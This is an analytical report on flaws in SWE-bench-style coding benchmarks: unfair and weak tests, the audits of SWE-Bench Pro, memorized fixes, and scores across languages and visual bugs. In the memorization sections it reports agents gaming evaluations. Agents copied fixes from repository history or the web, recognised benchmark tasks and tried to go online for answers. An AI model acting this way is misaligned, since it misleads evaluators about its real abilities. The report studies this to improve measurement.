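With the problem statement alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 8.2%. These additions raised their scores to 25.9% and 22.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. That is probably part of the reason, but the requirements also settle design decisions that an engineer would otherwise have to make, which would help even if every test were fair. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the setup measures whether a model can carry out a change from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. Pro's tasks are longer than Verified's, but they leave fewer decisions to the model.

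Scale also had people check whether each test was relevant to the task and not too broad. It relied on the requirements to deal with overly strict tests, so a correct patch could still fail if the requirements' writer missed a detail. Deng and colleagues listed this among the benchmark's limitations.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

Pro's eight-month rise from 23.3% to 80.3% started from an artificially low figure. The 23.3% comes from GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results, which had no $2 cap. CAIS also found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a bare command-line scaffold.

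The best score is much lower on Scale Labs' own leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is first with 61.5%. However, that leaderboard does not include the Claude models that have the highest developer-reported scores. Models clearly got better at these tasks in those eight months, but part of the 57-point rise came from larger budgets and better scaffolds.

### The July audit of Pro

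In July, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks. The filter compared the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

AI agents built on Codex carried out one review. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell whether a detail missing from the instructions could be found in nearby code. They investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public split.

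In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. Their labels for the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also says that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, although the engineers' total leaves out 37 of the 286 flagged tasks.

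The faults fell into four groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand an implementation detail that the description leaves open | Too low |
| Unstated requirements | The tests enforce something that a programmer could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Weak tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes | Too high |
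| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, again from Open Library. The description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. It pointed out that issues and pull requests come from long exchanges between people and do not always make clean, self-contained tasks.

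Others had already reached similar conclusions. The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, an independent reviewer who had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help urged people not to switch to it. One of the tasks came from Flipt, a tool for turning software features on and off. Flipt's "is not one of" rule had a bug that made it behave like "is one of", and the tests were written to match the bug. For example, 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. However, the reviewer's most common complaint was weak tests.

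According to Morph, a company that sells AI coding services, Datacurve reported in May that Pro's tests wrongly rejected a correct solution in 24% of the attempts it reviewed and wrongly accepted a bad one in 8.5%. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's judges later flagged 35% of the public tasks for overly strict tests, or 31% when the 75 tasks already known to have this fault are excluded. Aggarwal and Hu had no known-good Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms, so their figure is less certain than the one for Verified. Still, such different methods would be unlikely to all find this many faults in a sound benchmark.

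### Scores above the ceiling

Imagine a programmer who fixes every issue correctly but cannot know the extra details that unfair tests demand. On Verified, this programmer would fail the 82 faulty tasks and score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The best reported score when OpenAI published its audit, 80.9%, was just below this ceiling, but two months later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% equals 477.5 tasks (the half comes from averaging or rounding). Even if it solved all 418 remaining tasks, it must also have passed at least about 59 of the 82 faulty ones. Vals AI's 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 implies at least 67. GPT-5.2 could have reached its 80% without passing any faulty task, but OpenAI found that it had solved 31 tasks considered almost impossible.

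A score of 80.3% on Pro means 587 tasks passed. The engineers found no fault in 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 they judged broken. But some of those 249 have weak tests, which make a task easier to pass and so don't lower the ceiling. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%, or about 30. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that all of those tasks are among the ones judged broken.

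| Benchmark and count | Tasks that could fail a correct patch | Ceiling | Reported score | Fewest such tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 82 | 83.6% | 95.5% | 59 |
| Pro, engineers' full count | 249 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |
| Pro, engineers' count without weak tests | 180 | 75.4% | 80.3% | 36 |
| Pro, agents' full count | 200 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
| Pro, agents' count without weak tests | 170 | 76.7% | 80.3% | 26 |

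The excess on Pro is therefore much smaller than it first appears, but it has since grown. Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, reported by Anthropic in September. If that score is for the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 106 of the 180 tasks that could fail a correct patch.

The same arithmetic shows how a model might score on the sound tasks alone. If Mythos 5 passed all 82 faulty tasks in Verified, it solved 395.5 of the other 418, or 94.6%. If it passed only 59 of the faulty tasks, it solved practically all of the sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks would hardly change its score. On Pro, using the engineers' full count, the possible range is 70% to 100%. Lower scores on Verified are also uncertain. GPT-5.2's 80% could correspond to anything from 76% to 96% on the sound tasks.

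### How a model passes an unfair test

A model could pass these tests by working out the missing detail from the surrounding code. The Pylint module that was meant to contain `get_annotation` also has a `get_visibility` function, so a programmer who copied the naming style might well choose the right name. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks where the tests accept only one of several choices, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, and nearly all the leading agents made that choice. Following a project's conventions without being told is a useful skill for a system that works alone, so a pass earned this way should count in the model's favor.

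Following a codebase's conventions can also make a correct patch fail. In django-16667, a form for entering dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue as written, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the same form returns whatever the user submitted, so a programmer who followed the existing code would fail the test. A model that produces "0-0-0" may have made a lucky guess, but it may also have seen the answer before.

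OpenAI favored memory as the explanation for these passes. In one Django task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. If many of the passes came from memory, they would not be evidence of how a model handles a new project.

Reviewers may also have called some tests unfair when a careful programmer could have passed them. OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but "impossible" is too strong for some of them. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, compared with 88% of the others. These entries averaged only about 75% overall, so systems much weaker than Mythos 5 were passing dozens of supposedly unfair tests.

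Aggarwal and Hu then checked whether the flagged tests were rejecting good patches. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite the tests for the 108 tasks involved, loosening only what the issue leaves open. Claude never saw the failed patches. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with both the gold patch and the patches that had passed before. Claude declined to change the tests for 15 tasks because it considered them fair. With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

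Any looser test will let more patches through, including bad ones, so they repeated the exercise on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to loosen something, 29% of the failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks. When it was free to decline, it loosened no tests on any of the 79 tasks. This is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject correct work, but weaker evidence about how many, since Claude was also one of the two judges and some of its new tests were too loose. One, for a Pylint task, would accept a made-up location such as `/tmp/pylint`.

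If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit. Unfair tests may therefore understate the real ability of weaker systems by up to 12 points, while the strongest models may be passing the same tests from memory.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the passes by cause. To help separate the causes, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the hidden details, first with only the issue and then with access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that gives the correct details without seeing the code has probably memorized them.

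### OpenAI's interest and the missing labels

OpenAI had something to gain from Pro's retirement. The title of Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses OpenAI of a double standard for disowning the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook its model. Morph lists Grok 4.5 at 64.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, a lead of less than one task.

A better reason for suspicion is that OpenAI's products did poorly on Pro. In the coding index compiled by Artificial Analysis, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, according to The Decoder. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis made that change weeks before OpenAI's audit, and for a different reason: some models had been copying answers from the projects'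 history. OpenAI's commercial interest may have influenced when it looked for faults, but the outside reviews support its main finding.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI published its conclusions from both audits without labels showing which tasks it had judged broken, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* notes (Ganhotra, 2026). It had released its reviewers' labels in 2024. Without the new labels, nobody else can check the 82 or the 249, or calculate a model's score on the sound tasks. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the unstated details its tests require and a second score on any cleaner subset.

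Scale AI released a revised public split, SWE-Bench Pro V2, on September 22. According to Morph, which cites Scale's documentation, V2 has 642 validated tasks, 89 fewer than before. OpenAI's reviews had judged at least 200 of the original tasks broken, so Scale must have repaired many of those or disagreed about them. Scale reports that the gold patches pass on all 642 tasks, but this check cannot reveal a test that only the gold patch can satisfy, and the gold patches also passed in the Pylint and SymPy tasks. A month later, Scale Labs' leaderboard page still described the 731-task version and did not mention OpenAI's audit.

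DeepSWE, which replaced Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, also has gaps in its instructions. *TestJack* (2026), a study that audits coding benchmarks with generated tests, classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. In the two cases it examines closely, however, the official tests do not check the detail that the instructions leave open, and every attempt it audited passed. Vague instructions do not cause unfair failures if the tests accept every reasonable reading of them.

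## Memorized and looked-up answers

The strongest models pass dozens of SWE-bench Verified tests that require details missing from the issue, which suggests they sometimes already have the answer. A model can recall a fix from its training data or find it while working on the task, in the project's files or on the web. Testers can prevent lookup by blocking web access and deleting the project's later history, but they can't remove anything from a model's memory.

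### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tests for recall by giving ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asking which file needs to change. Someone who has never seen the project can rarely tell, so frequent correct answers suggest recall. An answer counts as correct if the gold patch edits that file. The text of about a quarter of the issues reveals the file's path, so the researchers also scored the other issues separately.

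| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, no path in the text | Claude Opus 4, all issues | Claude Opus 4, no path in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (200 sampled) | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 56% | 42% |

Some of this is ordinary knowledge. A model that knows Django well can guess that a username check belongs in a file called `validators.py`. Verified also has unusually clear issues, because OpenAI's reviewers removed the vague ones. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, since both sets come from the same projects and neither consists of issues that reviewers had approved. On the newer issues, o3's accuracy is 10 points lower and Opus 4's is 15 points lower. Having seen the particular issue seems to matter more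 than familiarity with the 12 projects, because both models did about as well on newer issues from those projects as on issues from projects like NumPy and PyTorch. Liang and colleagues, however, thought familiarity with the projects was the more dramatic effect.

The researchers also gave models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one block of the real fix exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, up from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because almost a third of the fixes in Verified change only one or two lines. The researchers did not compare these results with results on newer issues.

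*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a similar file-naming test. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named at least one correct file in 71% of the Verified tasks, compared with 30% of 50 issues from September 2025. When also given a list of the project's files, it did so in 82% of the Verified tasks, 70% of the September issues and 82% of 109 issues from January 2025. In a normal SWE-bench run the model can list the files, so remembering where a bug is may save time without adding much to the score.

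### Reciting the fix

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could recall the fixes themselves. It gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests for each Verified task. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much new information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, a second judge checked the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

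All three models recited something from memory. GPT-5.2 was given part of the title of an issue about a Django bug, which caused a needless database query when a login had no username. It gave the method and the exact condition that the fix added. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for an Astropy task and quoted the code the fix changed, including the comment above it. The fix only deleted code, so the lines Opus quoted were already in Astropy's public code. They are therefore better evidence that Opus had seen the project than that it had seen the fix.

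Given only the ID of the Django username task described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Its pattern began with `^`, as in the merged fix, rather than the `\A` proposed in the bug report, so its training data probably included the merged code.

These recitations show that the models had been exposed to the projects' code, and in at least two cases to the fix. They don't show how much this exposure raises a score. OpenAI published only one example per model and didn't say how many tasks each could recite. A model may also recite a fix it could easily have worked out, such as the username fix, which the bug report nearly spells out.

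GPT-5.2's recollection of `edit_only`, the Django setting that the hidden tests require, is stronger evidence because it came during a real attempt at a task, though only one task. GPT-5.2 noted that the code it was working on might be older than the setting, and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

OpenAI found less contamination when it probed SWE-Bench Pro. The cases were rarer and milder, and no model recited a complete gold patch.

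### How many points memory adds

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that training on public data does not invalidate the benchmark. Scores were close to zero at first, which Press (2026) takes as proof that models do not memorize the answers. This is a good argument about the models of 2023, which had trained on much of GitHub and still failed almost every task. It is weaker for later models, since Claude Opus 4 reproduced fixes word for word more than twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

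Another approach is to check whether a model does better on issues fixed before its training data ended, as it should if recall helps. The original SWE-bench paper reported no link between difficulty and date, which *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites as a reason to think contamination has a limited effect. But Claude 2 had solved only about 45 of the 2,294 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which keeps collecting new issues, compared models' scores on those issues with their Verified scores and concluded that some of the Verified scores may be inflated. Newer issues may also be harder or less clearly written, which complicates all such comparisons.

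*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by disguising the code while keeping each task's bug and tests the same. Its software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders the code, and rewrites the part near the bug so that it behaves the same way. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points |
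|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so Gemini's score would probably fall less on the whole benchmark. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The models also had to explore more. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

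Odd names might make issues harder to solve even in an unfamiliar project. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) with or without the disguise. That supports their explanation, but a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

The drops of 6 to 14 points are the best available estimate of how much familiarity adds, but they don't isolate the effect of memorized answers. Part of the loss comes from models being less able to use general knowledge of Django or SymPy, which an experienced engineer would also have. The drops can also miss some memorization, because a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can still apply it after the names have changed.

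The results for GPT-5.4-mini also show why date comparisons can mislead. It scored about 30 points lower on the new issues than on Verified, but disguising the Verified code lowered its score by only 11 points. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the new issues being harder.

*BenchChecker* (2026) excluded the tasks it classed as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on Verified. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would take an entry from 75% to about 66%. On tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had estimated would take one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Verified has only 42 of these tasks, but they are closest to the long work that matters for autonomy.

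A November post on the SWE-bench (2025) blog reports that, on average, only 6.7% of the patches in a SWE-bench Verified submission contained the gold patch's exact code, ignoring comments. The highest share in any submission was 13%. Some of these matches will be short fixes that two people would write identically, and the check would miss fixes that a model had memorized but wrote differently.

### What developers disclose

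Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged memorization in their launch material. In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Ganhotra, Anthropic wrote that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version in other programming languages. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a different coding benchmark, Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Ganhotra complains that the labs add such footnotes but keep reporting the scores.

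Removing the flagged tasks makes a score more informative. But if those tasks are easier than the rest, removing them lowers the score even when memory made no difference. And if two developers' screens flag different tasks, their scores no longer cover the same set.

In April 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Two months earlier, OpenAI had recommended Pro as the less contaminated benchmark.

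### Fixes left in the project's history

In 2025, users discovered that the stored history of a project sometimes included changes made after the task's starting point. Some agents had read the later change that fixed the bug they were given. The maintainers had tried to remove the later history but missed part of it. They said the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs, though they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. They then rebuilt the test environments without the later history and cleaned them up further in early 2026. Cognition had also removed the later history when it tested Devin in March 2024.

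SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites one report of it from 2025 and another from 2026. According to VentureBeat, a May 2026 audit by Datacurve found that Pro's environments still contained the full repository history and that Claude had been reading the answers there.

Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June because of this kind of copying, The Decoder reported. The index now gives a passing attempt zero if the agent obtained the solution from elsewhere, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On the command-line tests, an agent keeps its marks if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out.

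### Fixes found on the web

Deleting the project's history doesn't stop an agent with web access from finding the fix, because the fix is also on the project's public page. Cursor measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes by having an AI agent read 731 of its runs on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus found the merged fix or the repaired file on the web in 57% of the runs and took the fix from the project's history in another 9%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs.

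Opus had passed about 637 tasks and looked up the answer in about 400 of them. When Cursor restricted access to the history and the web, its score fell 14 points, or about 103 tasks. Opus could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without looking, though it may have remembered some of those fixes. The remaining 37% of passed tasks therefore understates how many it could solve without looking up the answer.

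Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had little reason to invent that result, since it sells the model. Jain adds that the size of the effect depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to find answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the effect varied widely between models:

| Model and effort setting | Standard setup | History and web restricted | Fall in points |
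|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard setup and by 6 with restrictions, so over half of the apparent improvement between the two versions came from access to the answers.

### Models that recognize a benchmark

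An agent has more reason to search for a published fix if it realizes the bug is old. Jain describes a task in which the agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear, and the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it.

Snorkel AI looked for signs of such awareness in runs on its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports them in 49% of Claude Fable 5's runs on 50 tasks, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that its task seemed to match a change in the public project, and it checked whether it could go online to see that change.

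These rates measure what models write down, and Snorkel could read only some models' reasoning, so comparisons between companies are uncertain. Even a brief mention of hidden tests counts as a sign of awareness, such as one GPT-5.5 made while planning an ordinary solution, so awareness is much more common than cheating. In Snorkel's first published results, before Fable 5, under 1% of runs showed signs of cheating, even though agents had internet access. Snorkel has since limited that access to an approved list of sites, and its leaderboard by default leaves out the 12 of 100 tasks that some agent had passed by cheating.

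*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites research in which agents kept looking for answers even without network access. They did so less when the prompt named the forbidden sources.

### Which claims about scores survive

The best models have improved greatly at repairing code. Familiarity raised scores by 6 to 14 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and looking up answers added 14 points to Opus 4.8's score on Pro. Both effects are far too small to explain the rise on Verified from 33.2% to 95.5%. How much memory raises the top scores is less certain, because Chen and colleagues tested models that scored between 45% and 73%, and memory may matter more above 90%.

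Rankings are less reliable, since models differ in how much they remember and how often they look things up. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 13 points to under 8 when Cursor restricted what the models could look up. A ranking needs at least that restriction to be a useful measure of repair skill. Epoch AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified have it, but it does not stop models from recalling memorized answers, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

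A model's score on old public issues also doesn't measure the share of new bugs it would fix alone. Looking for an existing fix is sensible, and an engineer who found one would use it. But people would want an autonomous system for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which have no answer to find or remember.

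## The same method on other languages, newer issues and visual bugs

If SWE-bench measures a general skill at repairing code, a model that scores well on it should also score well on similar tasks from other projects. Several groups have built such tasks, keeping the format of an issue plus hidden tests but changing the programming language, the age of the issues or the kind of bug. In 2025, models scored much lower on these sets than on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, warned of "overfitted" agents that had adapted to one dataset and no longer did well on others. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, raised the same concern.

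But a score can also fall because the fixes are bigger, the issues are vaguer, the tests are stricter, or the agent's tools only support Python. Contamination also widens the gap by raising the score on Verified. To tell these causes apart, we need a comparison in which only one of them changes.

| Benchmark | Built by | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Environments | Check on task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
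| Multi-SWE-bench | ByteDance | 1,632 | 39 | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ | By hand | Expert annotators |
| SWE-PolyBench | Amazon | 2,110 | 21 | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python | By hand | None by people |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kabir, with the SWE-bench team | 300 | 42 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | By hand | Manual check of each task |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | SWE-bench team (Princeton, Stanford and others) | 619 | 17 | Mainly JavaScript | By hand | Manual check of each task |
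| SWE-bench-Live | Microsoft | 1,319 at first | 93 | Python | AI agent | Repeated test runs |
| SWE-rebench | Nebius, a cloud company | 294 at first | 169 | Python | Language model and scripts | Labels predicted by a model |

### Other programming languages

ByteDance built *Multi-SWE-bench* because some models that did well on Python struggled in other languages. Zhang and colleagues report that the work took 68 annotators about a year and that the best result in early 2025 was 19.32%. Some of the failures were probably unfair, as in the Pylint task whose tests call a function that the issue never names. In September 2025, ByteDance gave every task hints that describe the newly defined variables in the fix and its tests. The published version adds 500 Python tasks, for a total of 2,132. Verified also has 500 tasks, and if they are the same ones, Python has the advantage of well-known issues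 and short fixes as well as any advantage of the language itself.

SWE-PolyBench allows a fairer comparison because Rashid and colleagues chose projects in all four languages by the same rules and left out every project in SWE-bench. They adapted three scaffolds, including the open-source coding assistant Aider, to work with languages other than Python, then ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in each.

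| Scaffold | Python | Java | TypeScript | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 24.1% | 15.8% | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | 24.1% | 16.4% | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| Agentless | 20.1% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

Python has the highest score in every row, and in most rows its lead is larger than chance would explain. The scaffold also matters a great deal. The same model solved almost twice as many JavaScript tasks in Aider as in SWE-agent, although the two scaffolds tied on Python. A low score in another language therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

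Scores are not always lower for languages with larger fixes. Java fixes edit 3.6 files on average, the most of any language, yet Java comes second in every row. Across the whole benchmark, though, Aider's score fell from 17.7% on one-file fixes to 7.9% on fixes to five or more files. Rashid and colleagues caution that, without a human review of the tests, they cannot tell whether larger changes are harder or just have more demanding tests. Amazon Science has since announced a verified subset on its *SWE-PolyBench* page.

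Kabir, who built SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, dealt with that problem at the start by rejecting vague issues and tests that would fail a valid solution. The median gold patch changes only 10 lines. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the tasks using SWE-agent, compared with 63% on Verified. Longer fixes and unfair tests are unlikely to explain this 20-point gap. The remaining possible explanations are differences in programming language, differences in scaffold, and familiarity with Verified.

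The rates varied widely between languages:

| Language | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 58% |
| Java | 43 | 53% |
| PHP | 43 | 49% |
| Ruby | 44 | 43% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 35% |
| Go | 42 | 31% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 29% |

Each rate has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, so languages in neighboring rows could easily swap places. Rust's lead over C and C++ is too large for that, and Rust fixes were longer on average. Java also beat JavaScript and TypeScript here, as it did on SWE-PolyBench. Kabir tested only one model and could not tell how much of the variation came from the languages rather than the particular tasks.

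Much of the gap in these 2025 scores has since closed. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on Verified. The same model scored 76.1% on Multilingual in Cursor's 2026 runs, which restricted access to the projects' history and the web. The scaffold alone could account for a difference of about 5 points between two setups. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 82.0% under Cursor's restrictions. The best models can now evidently repair code in many languages, though Multilingual's tasks are public too, and models may have memorized some of them.

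Of the three sets, Multilingual now appears regularly in model launches. Anthropic included it in the launch of Claude Opus 4.7. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the August report on a model for scientific work, describes running it in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench also keeps a Multilingual leaderboard, where all models run in the same standard environment. Researchers are still adding languages and platforms. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with later additions, lists a 500-task Rust set and a 50-task set from a single mobile app, both from February 2026.

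### Bugs that need a picture

Many bugs in web pages and charts are easier to show than to describe. The SWE-bench team collected such bugs in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, released in October 2024. Its tasks come from JavaScript libraries for things like maps, diagrams and page layouts, and each has an image or video in the issue or the tests. In 69 tasks, the tests compare screenshots pixel by pixel. The researchers judged the images necessary for solving 83.5% of the tasks whose issues had them.

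The best 2024 score was 12.2%. The leading open-source agents did badly, mostly because their builders had designed them for Python. Agentless, for example, first outlines the project's classes and functions with a tool that reads only Python. Even after the researchers substituted a standard JavaScript tool, Agentless scored 0% on the development tasks. They then spent 15 hours writing a new parser (a program that breaks code into its parts). They left out two other leading agents because adapting them would have meant largely rebuilding them.

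The new parser still missed a lot. In a task from Grommet, a library of page components, the faulty component, `Tab`, was written in a compact JavaScript style that Agentless did not recognize as a component. `Tab` was therefore missing from the outline given to the model, which wrote a new one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the raw code, it identified `Tab` as the source of the bug.

This reversed the ranking of the two scaffolds. With GPT-4o, Agentless had beaten SWE-agent by almost 14 points on SWE-bench Lite, but on Multimodal it scored 3.1% and the original SWE-agent scored 12.0%. The model was nominally the same, so much of Agentless's advantage on Lite must have depended on the kind of project. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own steps, and this autonomy helped more once Agentless's fixed pipeline no longer suited the code.

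The images themselves made a smaller difference. On the development tasks, removing them lowered SWE-agent's score from 11% to 8% with GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about three tasks each. Giving the agent a browser and a screenshot tool barely changed its score on the main test set. Reviewers also estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 9% of Verified's. Low scores on Multimodal in 2024 therefore reflected long tasks and tools tied to Python, as well as some trouble with images.

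SWE-bench has scored Multimodal on a private test split since January 2025, and the website now lists 480 tasks.

### Building an environment for every new issue

The slowest part of making these benchmarks is getting old versions of each project to install and run. SWE-bench Multimodal needed about ten hours of work on each repository, and only 679 of its 1,478 candidate tasks could be run. That is too slow for a benchmark that is renewed every month, so Microsoft and Nebius automated the work.

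Microsoft's tool, RepoLaunch, uses AI agents. It prepares each task in five steps:

1. A model picks out files likely to contain setup instructions, such as the README.
2. It chooses a basic Docker container with the right version of Python.
3. An agent installs the project inside the container, reading any errors and trying again. It can search the web for help.
4. Another agent runs the project's tests and sends any failures back to the first.
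5. Once the tests pass, the tool saves the container.

Old projects often fail to install because Python's installer fetches the newest version of every library, which may no longer work with the old code. RepoLaunch avoids this with a "time machine", a proxy that offers only library versions released before the code's date. Microsoft then runs the tests several times, both with and without the gold patch, and drops any task whose results vary between runs. The first release of SWE-bench-Live covered issues from January 2024 to April 2025, and Microsoft planned to add more each month.

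Nebius chose a cheaper method for *SWE-rebench*. A language model reads the setup files, writes up to three installation recipes and corrects them from the error logs. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Nebius started with about 450,000 pull requests and ended up with 21,336 tasks. It offers them mainly as training material for coding agents and uses a much smaller, regularly renewed set as the benchmark. Nebius runs every model itself, in the same simple scaffold, five times each. It also marks any result based on issues older than the model's release.

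*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the approach to tasks in any programming language, and *BenchMeUp* (2026) extends it to other kinds of programming work, building benchmarks from a researcher's written specification. Automated collection makes new tests easy to produce, but it also lets developers train models on thousands of tasks in this format. A model trained this way may do well on all of these benchmarks without being as good at work in other formats.

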